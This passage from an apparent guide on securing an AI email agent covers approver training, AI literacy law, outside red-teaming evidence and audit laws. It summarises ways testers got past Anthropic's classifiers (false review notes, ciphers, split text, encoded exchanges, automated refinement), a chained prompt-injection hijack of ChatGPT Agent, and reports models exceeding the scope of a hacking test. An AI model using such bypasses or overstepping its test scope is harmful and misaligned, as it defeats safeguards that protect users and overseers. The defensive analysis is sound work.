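An approver sees only what the agent shows, and an attack can stay hidden from that view, as most scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena required. Training approvers to recognise suspicious text is of little use when they never see the text, whereas the recipient of a phishing email can inspect the sender's address and the link.

Approvers therefore need a check that doesn't rely on the agent's description of its action. At the email company, the reviewer can open the attachment, read the customer's name in it and look up the recipient in the customer records. The check takes minutes to learn, but the company has to give the reviewer time to do it and access to the records.

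Developers can build part of this check into the display. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original instruction, showing the exact file and recipient, and taking these facts from a separate record of events instead of the agent's description. They also let their monitoring software block actions by itself, which cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. They didn't compare this directly with human approval, but the improvement is larger than any that phishing training has shown in a big randomised trial.

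The finding about reports probably applies best to AI agents. One employee who reports a strange request can protect everyone else, as long as the report reaches someone who can stop the agent.

### When to train

Many organisations train people when they join and once a year after that. UC San Diego Health's personnel system assigns the security course to new employees, who have a few weeks to complete it, and assigns it again after 365 days. In an average month of the trial, 83.7% of staff were up to date. The date of the course made little difference, so the company with the email agent shouldn't rely on a yearly session.

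Staff who approve an AI agent's requests should practise before they judge their first real one, and again when the agent gets a new tool. Someone who has only reviewed attachments has not practised spotting a fraudulent refund. After an incident, the company can show staff the actual request within days, while people still remember the event. Testers need to practise more often, whenever researchers publish a new class of attack.

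*TrainShield* (2026) tested training that starts when a risky event occurs on the user's computer. Participants used it for about two weeks and generally preferred it to traditional courses. The study used questionnaires and had no comparison group, so the training's effect on behaviour is unknown.

### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The duty to train staff in Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers all providers and deployers, including a company whose agent is not high-risk. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it in July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches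 a particular level.

The measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system, and the people it affects. They must also cover contractors and other outsiders who operate the system for the organisation. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

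The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends recording the type, content, length and participants of each training measure, and refreshing the training when the systems or their use change. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission.

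The article does not mention prompt injection or require any test of whether training works. A company could comply by giving its approvers a suitable introduction to AI and keeping good records, even if those approvers still let through half of all malicious requests.

### Measures better than attendance

An attendance list shows who sat through a course. To find out whether approvers do their job, the company can plant malicious requests among the real ones and measure three things:

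- Reports per simulated attack: how many employees report each planted request, as a share of those who saw it.
- Time to report: how long it takes from the moment the request appears until someone reports it.
- Approval errors: the share of malicious requests that people approve, together with the share of genuine ones that they refuse.

Like the regression suite, a planted test should include many legitimate actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, used 11 actions that the user's task required and 7 that went beyond it. The company also needs a control group, because approval errors may fall from one quarter to the next only because the planted requests were easier to spot.

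#### A trial with 20 approvers

Suppose 20 employees of the email company take turns reviewing attachments. The company picks ten at random for a one-hour exercise with past attacks, and the other ten take it later. Over the next quarter, each employee receives six planted requests to send a customer's file to the wrong person. If an employee approves one, software blocks the file. Each group also handles 260 genuine requests.

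| | No exercise | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests approved | 33 of 60 (55%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Planted requests reported | 12 of 60 (20%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Median time to report | 3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Genuine requests refused | 21 of 260 (8%) | 34 of 260 (13%) |

The exercise seems to have cut wrong approvals by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 33-point drop to a 3-point rise. By the formula used earlier to compare two versions of the agent, the company would need about 170 planted requests per group to detect a difference of this size reliably, or nearly three quarters of testing. The rise in reports is clearer, with an interval of about 9 to 41 points. Both intervals should be wider, because each person's six decisions are not independent.

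Suppose an attacker sends five emails, and each one results in a request to a different approver. If the approvers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them lets a file out is 98% without the exercise (1 − 0.45⁵) and 92% with it (1 − 0.60⁵). The exercise has a much larger effect on the chance that at least one of them reports the attack, which rises from 67% to 95%.

The exercise therefore does little to keep Northgate's contract inside the company, and the software check on recipients has to do that. The exercise is mainly useful as an early warning, so that an engineer can suspend attachments before the attacker's later emails arrive. This works only if people are willing to report a request even after they have approved it. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their phishing test results would not affect their employment, and the email company should make the same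 promise.

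## Whether outside assessments improve security

The email company's own staff wrote its test suite, repaired the agent and planned the training, so they may all have overlooked the same weakness. The company could pay an outside specialist to test the agent again. Whether that makes the agent more secure depends on several claims, and evidence for one doesn't prove the others.

Suppose outside testers report eight weaknesses in a company's AI agent, three of which the company already knew about. The company repairs six of the eight. A different team attacks the agent before and after the repairs, and the team's success rate falls from 9% to 3%. No thefts occur in the year before or the year after, so the lack of thefts doesn't show whether the repairs prevented any.

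| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find what insiders missed | A record of what the insiders already knew | Five new weaknesses |
| The organisation repairs what they find | The outcome and date of each repair | Six of eight |
| Later attacks succeed less often | Tests of equal strength before and after | 9% falls to 3% |
| Fewer incidents follow | Incident counts, compared with similar organisations that had no assessment | Nothing can be concluded |

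### What government testers found

The best public evidence that outsiders find new flaws comes from two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that does tasks on a computer and websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, these could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

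Both vulnerabilities were traditional software flaws, and CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A tester who knew only conventional software might have reported the bugs as harmless, while one who knew only prompt injection might never have found them.

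CAISI attacked the released product, which OpenAI had already tested itself, so OpenAI's own staff had evidently missed these flaws.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described faults in OpenAI's product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed these faults.

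Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day, describes what the two bodies found in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters designed to stop jailbreaks:

- A false note that a person had already reviewed the material could get it past early classifiers.
- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests.
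- Harmful text got through when testers split it into harmless-looking pieces within a longer passage.
- One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a form that the classifiers didn't detect.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

The agencies confirm the work but add little detail. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' accounts. CAISI does the same, and credits its own research with concrete improvements. The companies' admissions are still credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own products.

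#### Access and expertise

These testers had far more help than an ordinary consultancy would get. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic let the testers see its classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. The findings therefore show what well-informed experts can discover. OpenAI notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for outsiders to reach without this access.

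Subject expertise matters as well as access. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates to attack ChatGPT Agent before its launch. They submitted 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

CAISI's agent-hijacking test, published in January 2025, is weaker evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss. CAISI found that the new injections far outperformed existing ones on simulated office tasks and also worked in simulated banking, travel and Slack tasks. Skilled testers can therefore find attacks that a standard set lacks, but the test doesn't show that the developer's own testers would have missed them, because nobody gave those testers the same task.

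The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena has the same limitation, although its participants beat every model. It does help later tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the organisers share attack data with CAISI, which plans to use it to improve its own measurements.

A company that wants to know what outside assessors add can list every weakness it knows about before they start. Without that list, someone will probably say afterwards that the team already knew about what the assessors found.

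### How quickly developers made repairs

OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. Conventional software flaws are often easy to fix once someone has described them, and fixing these was enough to stop the attack. The fix can't have eliminated prompt injection itself, since three months later OpenAI still considered that problem unlikely to be fully solved.

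In response to UK AISI's reports, OpenAI changed the engineering of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. It doesn't say how long it took to address these findings or whether it fixed all of them.

Anthropic gives no times either, but it describes one substantial change. It restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack that included the encoded universal jailbreak, though it could have patched only that one attack. It patched the weakness to false review notes and was still working to address the automatically refined jailbreak when it published its account.

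A fuller record exists for gpt-oss, a set of OpenAI models that anyone can download. OpenAI tested how dangerous these models could become if a criminal fine-tuned them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore work out how much of the advice OpenAI took, which they can't do when a company lists only a few successful repairs.

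Other accounts are more open to selection for good outcomes, because OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, and any company can choose not to mention an assessment that led to nothing. These examples therefore show that developers can act quickly on outside findings, but not how often they do. They also provide little evidence about how the email company would respond, since it might have one engineer for the work and would depend on its provider for any change to the model.

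### Evidence from repeated tests

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much work.

UK AISI compared two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, rather than one system before and after repairs. One search of each system is also weak evidence of how long the next expert would take to find a jailbreak. UK AISI found much less progress for some systems and for requests unrelated to biology, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

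More capable models don't seem to automatically have better safeguards. UK AISI plotted models' scores on a hard science test against their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation). It concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Outside testing may be part of that effort, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the company's other work.

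UK AISI's work at OpenAI comes closer to a proper retest, because the same testers returned to successive versions of the same safeguards. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks, and their attempts set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finding such an attack. The testers also knew the system better by then, which should have made their job easier. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it gives no success rates.

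#### Scores from successive GPT models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores from the company's own tests with known prompt injections. One test covers connectors, which link a model to outside services, and another covers search and calls to other software. A score of 100% means the model resisted every attack.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
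| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and calls to software | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Models clearly became better at resisting these attacks. On a separate jailbreak test, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. That test left out the production safeguards, where some of the repairs would take effect.

None of this improvement can be credited to outsiders specifically, because OpenAI also used its own testers, user reports and automated attackers such as GPT-Red over the same period.

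#### An earlier audit of face analysis

One of the clearest retests of audited AI products measured accuracy, not security. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested software from the three companies named in that audit and also tested software from two others. The table shows the error rates for women with darker skin.

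| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months, and all three improved. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, did worse than all three in the second round. This suggests that public criticism pushed the audited companies to act, but there are no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too.

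The companies also knew how the auditors had tested them, so they could have improved their results on the auditors' photographs more than on other people's faces, just as engineers can adjust a filter to fit the stored emails in a regression suite. The problem is worse in security because attackers, unlike photographs, change in response to better software.

### A clean result and a later break

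A test in which every attack fails is hard to interpret, as the history of Constitutional Classifiers shows. Before publishing the method, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which participants had to find one jailbreak that would get a model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Anthropic reported similar resistance for this version, but measured it with synthetic tests rather than thousands of hours of human attack.

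In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels of forbidden questions. It estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, also counts one universal jailbreak.

These results don't contradict each other. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours. NeuralTrust puts the earlier testing at a little over 3,000 hours, and the chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours would be:

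e^(−3,000 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 44%

The bounty could therefore have ended without a full break even if the prototype was no stronger than the public demonstration. One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but when successes are rare, finding no full break is only weak evidence of security.

#### The classifiers in 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers who all work at Anthropic, describes a new version that uses one-fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of requests in normal use. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

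Testing for 1,700 hours without a full break puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about one full break per 570 hours (3 divided by 1,700). This bound applies only to similar testers using similar methods, and results depend heavily on who is attacking. The UK AISI expert broke the later of its two systems in a little over seven hours.

Attackers have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so treating any current classifier as unbreakable would be unwise.

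An independent test in July was more favourable to Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The tools automatically combined known tricks, and the testers sent several hundred thousand prompts.

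| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in its weakest field, $58 for one that worked in every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI warns that the test doesn't certify the two strongest models as secure. Its estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. The test also covered each product's safeguards as a whole, so it didn't measure how much the classifiers contributed to Claude's result.

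If outside testers spend two weeks on the email agent and extract nothing, the company should record how many hours they worked, which version they attacked and how skilled they were. It should also keep the permission checks that would limit the damage from an attack they missed.

### Human testers and GPT-Red

A company might not need outside testers if an automated attacker finds more than people do. In a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for attacks that OpenAI had people write.

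OpenAI built GPT-Red, ran the comparison and published the result, and GPT-5.1 was several releases old by then. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people, their experience, or the time and attempts each side had. People can also do much better than 13%. In the competition held by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together succeeded in every scenario. The gap may therefore reflect the effort on each side as much as the abilities of people and machines.

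The overlap between human and automated successes matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for both kinds of testing. Out of 100 scenarios, GPT-Red would have failed in 16. If the human successes were spread evenly across all 100, people would have succeeded in about two of those 16. If people tended to succeed where GPT-Red failed, they could have succeeded in as many as 13. OpenAI doesn't report the overlap.

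GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a live system, the vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and got it to cancel another customer's order. But the goals were set in advance, and a person who knew the business might have noticed a way to lose money that the goals didn't cover.

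According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, OpenAI concedes that GPT-Red doesn't replace human testers for attacks that use images or take place over several turns. The article also says OpenAI won't release GPT-Red, so the email company would have to use a different and probably weaker attacker.

Some expert testers already combine human and automated testing. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own flaws. CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers with an automated system that started from a less effective jailbreak and improved it step by step.

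### Evidence on incidents

None of the AI assessments described above included a count of incidents before and after, or a comparison between assessed and unassessed organisations. Conventional computer security has a longer record, but much of it also covers flaws rather than break-ins.

Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Each programme cost a little under $600,000 over about three years. Outsiders paid by the programmes found 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's developers patched and listed in security notices, and 24% of those in Firefox. The researchers concluded that both programmes were good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers.

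This is good evidence that the bounties helped developers find and fix flaws, since it counts only flaws that they fixed. It can't show how many attacks the bounties prevented, because criminals might never have found some of those flaws and might have used others that nobody reported.

Penetration tests are harder to study because the report normally goes only to the client, who has little reason to publish it or to announce a later break-in. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, are easier to study because anyone can inspect the transactions and see many thefts. Many projects also publish their audit reports, so a researcher can check whether thieves take money less often from audited contracts. Insurers can make a similar comparison in private, because they ask customers about their security and later receive their claims.

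#### Selection bias

Selection bias can make these comparisons misleading, because organisations choose whether to buy an assessment and those that do may already be safer. Suppose 1,000 companies use email agents, and 400 are careful about permissions and repairs. Each year, 5% of the careful companies and 20% of the others have an incident. An outside assessment doesn't change either rate, but the careful companies are much more likely to buy one.

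| | Careful companies | Other companies | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an assessment | 300 | 100 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 8.75% |
| Didn't buy one | 100 | 500 | 5 + 100 = 105 | 17.5% |

The companies that had an assessment have half the incident rate of those that didn't, even though the assessment had no effect. A seller could truthfully advertise that its customers have half as many incidents as other companies.

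The bias can also make a useful assessment appear harmful. A company may hire testers because it has just been robbed, or because its insurer considers it a bad risk. Assessments may also lead companies to keep better logs and notice thefts that other companies miss.

FAR.AI's results could also be misread as evidence that outside testing improves security. The two models that resisted its attacks come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both invited CAISI and UK AISI to test their safeguards. But FAR.AI attributes the models' strength to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. A company that invests that much in security is also likely to invite outside testers, and the makers of the weaker models may have used them too.

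#### What a controlled study would need

A researcher could avoid selection bias by randomly choosing which companies receive an assessment this year and which wait until next year. If 10% of companies normally have an incident in a year and the assessment halves that, the study needs about 430 companies in each group to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier to compare two versions of an agent. If the assessment instead cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, each group needs about 2,300.

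A trial that counted successful test attacks instead of real incidents would need far fewer companies. At the end of the year, an independent team that didn't know which companies had been assessed could spend a day trying to get a customer file out of each company's agent. If the team succeeded at 60% of the unassessed companies and 30% of the assessed ones, about 40 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Such a trial would show whether assessments make attacks harder, but not whether they prevent crimes.

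Sellers and buyers could also learn from smaller studies. A consultancy with a waiting list could test the agents of customers at the back of the queue and compare them with the agents of customers it had already served. Long waiting lists can introduce their own biases, but all the customers in the comparison would have chosen to buy.

#### Harm from the assessment itself

A full account should also count incidents that testing causes. OpenAI reports that on 3 August 2026 UK AISI told it that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine test of their hacking abilities. The test had begun on 25 July in networks built to imitate real ones. OpenAI now wants clearer rules for monitoring such tests and stopping them.

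The email company faces a smaller version of this risk. Testers who attack the live agent might obtain real contracts, and a successful injection might send one to a real customer.

### Red teaming as a display

Critics argue that red teaming often changes nothing and mainly helps a company look responsible. Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". They accepted that it could be valuable but warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

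CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop with researchers, officials and companies for a more detailed criticism. It writes that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is announcing a measurement, but readers tend to take the statement as an assurance that the model will be safe. The measurement is also a poor one in several respects:

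- It can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none remains.
- The company often decides who the testers are, which harms they look for and what happens to their findings.
- Most exercises test a model on its own and not the system around it.
- There are no agreed best practices, so it's hard to tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.
- The result describes the system on the day of the test.

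The criticism is correct about the test itself, since a report that nobody acts on leaves the agent as weak as before. The company may even be worse off if managers relax because the test took place. But the findings can lead to repairs. OpenAI would not have fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that week if CAISI had not found them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because of an outside jailbreak.

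Using outsiders also addresses part of the complaint about companies that control their own tests. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe criticisms that members of in-house red teams may know too much about the system, rely on the developer's own list of harms and have backgrounds that are too similar. The researchers propose exercises open to the public, and 457 people enrolled in one they ran with the US standards institute NIST. Participants tried to make one system give harmful advice about food, another produce nonsensical travel plans and a third reveal the endings of films.

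Such an exercise may well uncover failures that a developer never considered. But Kennedy and colleagues don't report whether anyone fixed the systems or whether later attacks failed more often, so a critic could still argue that the exercise was just for show.

CSET suggests making the measurement more informative, for example by testing each model with and without its guardrails to see what they contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers both versions of their models. Neither company published the two success rates side by side, so outsiders still have to take the improvement largely on trust.

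## Choosing, briefing and checking outside specialists

AI developers' accounts show that outsiders can find flaws a company's own staff missed, but they don't show how often finding those flaws prevents a theft. The company with the email agent therefore has to decide whether to pay for an outside assessment based on its own circumstances.

### When to bring in outsiders

Outside specialists are most worth their fee when the agent can do something irreversible, such as letting a stranger read Northgate's contract, rather than something the company can correct, such as giving a wrong delivery date.

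Another good reason to hire outside specialists is that the company lacks the necessary skills. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software bugs with a prompt injection, and a company with one engineer may not have both kinds of expertise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI also found outside testers particularly valuable when a model gained new abilities or tools and no reliable benchmark existed yet. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The email company will be in a similar position when it gives its agent a web browser and the power to issue refunds.

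Some companies need outside specialists because other people won't accept results from in-house testing. A large customer may ask for independent proof before letting an AI agent handle its contracts, and a law or contract may require it.

In other cases, a company does better to spend on internal work first. If it has a list of known flaws that it hasn't repaired, it will pay outsiders to find them again. If it has no regression suite, it can't tell whether a later update has undone the repairs it paid for. A company that makes small changes every week also gets more from tests it can run itself, since an outside team can't return after each change.

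A company can have reasons both to hire outside specialists now and to wait. If the email company has a backlog of repairs and a refund tool due next month, it should keep the tool switched off, clear the backlog and then hire the specialists to test the tool.

### The break-even point

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose two outside testers work for 20 days each at $1,500 a day, for a total of $60,000. A theft of customer files would cost the company $2 million in compensation, legal fees and lost business. The assessment pays for itself within a year if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least:

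$60,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 3 percentage points

How hard that is depends on the risk before the assessment.

| Yearly chance of the loss before | Chance afterwards at break-even | Share of the risk the assessment must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% | 7% | 30% |
| 5% | 2% | 60% |
| 3% | 0% | 100% |

If the chance is below 3% to begin with, even a perfect assessment costs more than it saves.

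An assessment lowers the risk only if the testers find the weakness that a thief would have used and the company then repairs it. Suppose there is a 12% yearly chance of a theft through some weakness the company doesn't know about. The testers have a 50% chance of finding that weakness, and the company repairs 75% of what they report:

12% × 50% × 75% = 4.5 percentage points

That reduction is worth $90,000 a year. If the company fixes only 40% of the findings, the reduction is 2.4 points, worth $48,000 a year, and the company loses money on the assessment.

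Cheap fixes by the company's own staff also affect whether outside specialists are worth hiring. If an engineer can restrict the agent's search tool for $10,000 and cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 4%, the company should do that first. The specialists would then have to remove three-quarters of the remaining risk to be worth their fee.

The required reduction also depends on how long the benefit lasts. If a new model makes the findings obsolete after six months, the assessment has to lower the yearly rate by 6 points during that time, compared with 1.5 points if the benefit lasts two years.

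No company knows its yearly chance of a theft this precisely, but the calculation can still rule out bad purchases. A manager who thinks the chance is about 1% can't justify the fee by expected savings. The calculation leaves out staff time and repairs, which add to the cost. A loss that would bankrupt the company should also count for more than its average cost. Northgate's own losses matter too, even if the company never has to pay for them.

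### Kinds of specialist

| Specialist | What it is most likely to find | Access it needs | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Weaknesses in the whole system, including permissions and ordinary software | Instructions, tools, logs and a test copy | A fee for time, such as the illustrative $60,000 | The client pays and may hire it again |
| Crowd competition | Many attacks on a few set goals | A replica that strangers can safely attack | Prizes and the organiser's work | Participants have few ties to the client, but a sponsor may set the goals |
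| Bug bounty | Flaws an outsider can reach in the released product | Usually an ordinary account | A payment per valid flaw, and staff time to check reports | Hunters choose their methods, but the company decides what qualifies |
| Public institute | Serious misuse of the most capable models, and weaknesses in their safeguards | Often early models and details of safeguards | Public money and the developer's staff time | No fee from the developer, but it depends on the developer for access |
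| Auditor | Missing procedures, records and controls | Documents and interviews | An agreed fee | Professional or legal rules, though the client usually pays |

Published costs range from $20,000 in prizes for the competition held by Nasr and colleagues to almost $600,000 over about three years for each of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. The $20,000 doesn't include the work of building and judging the competition, and a browser has far more users and code than one company's email agent.

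Rewards can be a small part of a bounty's cost. In an invented example, the email company offers $1,000 per flaw and receives 200 reports, of which 12 are valid. It pays $12,000 in rewards, and its engineer spends 100 hours checking the reports, at half an hour each. The company should pay for each distinct weakness rather than for each successful email, since one person can send dozens of near-copies, as a participant in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did.

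Public institutes work mainly with the developers of the most advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a US order of June 2026 encourages these developers to give the government 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. Thirty calendar days is only slightly longer than the 20 business days that the European Commission's code suggests for most evaluations of serious risks. The email company can't expect a public institute to test its mailbox, but it can ask its provider which institutes have tested the model and what they found.

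#### Matching the specialist to the question

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes between several purposes of outside work. In Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outsiders may confirm a developer's own results, test its claims with different methods, or supply skills and staff it lacks. The email company could ask outsiders to:

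- repeat its 300 stored attack runs and check the scoring, which would show whether its figures are right
- attack the agent in their own way, which might reveal something the stored attacks don't cover
- write test cases for the new refund tool, which would add to the company's own work but provide no independent judgement of it.

A buyer who confuses these may pay for the wrong service. Repeating the stored attacks, for example, won't show whether new ones would fail.

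Document reviews have similar limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in use, and that reviewers who don't test the system are less able to find new routes of attack. Still, a reviewer can catch bad reasoning that a tester might miss, such as treating a lack of successful attacks as proof that no attack can succeed. A tester would be more useful to the email company at first, because it mainly needs to know whether customer files can get out.

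#### Choosing a firm

Choosing the right people matters more than choosing the right category of specialist. The company should ask who will do the work and which similar systems they have attacked, and request a past report with the client's details removed. It should also ask whether the firm sells guardrails, which would give it a reason to recommend them.

A short paid trial gives better evidence than a sales presentation. The company could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the agent and give two firms two days each to find them. If one finds seven and the other finds four, the difference could easily be chance, but the company can also compare how clearly each firm explains its attacks and whether it finds any real weaknesses beyond the planted ones. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can yet assess the most advanced models rigorously, and that different assessors'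 results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, but buyers of smaller assessments are likely to have the same difficulty.

### Laws and agreements that call for outsiders

Several American measures from 2026 deal with outside audits of AI, but they mostly concern the largest developers or the auditors themselves, not ordinary companies that use AI.

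#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Similar laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) don't require these audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

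The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on managing and reporting catastrophic risks. The act defines these as certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model readily followed instructions hidden in an email.

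Some of the act's terms would be useful in any contract. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

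Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which the email company will be able to read before it chooses a model. The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the rules. According to Morrison Foerster, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as making false statements or ignoring the developer's own safety framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois may also let developers comply through an equivalent federal regime if that regime requires independent audits.

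#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and application process. Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

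Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to seek certification. Under one version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have had to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive, so a company that buys one still has to defend its conduct.

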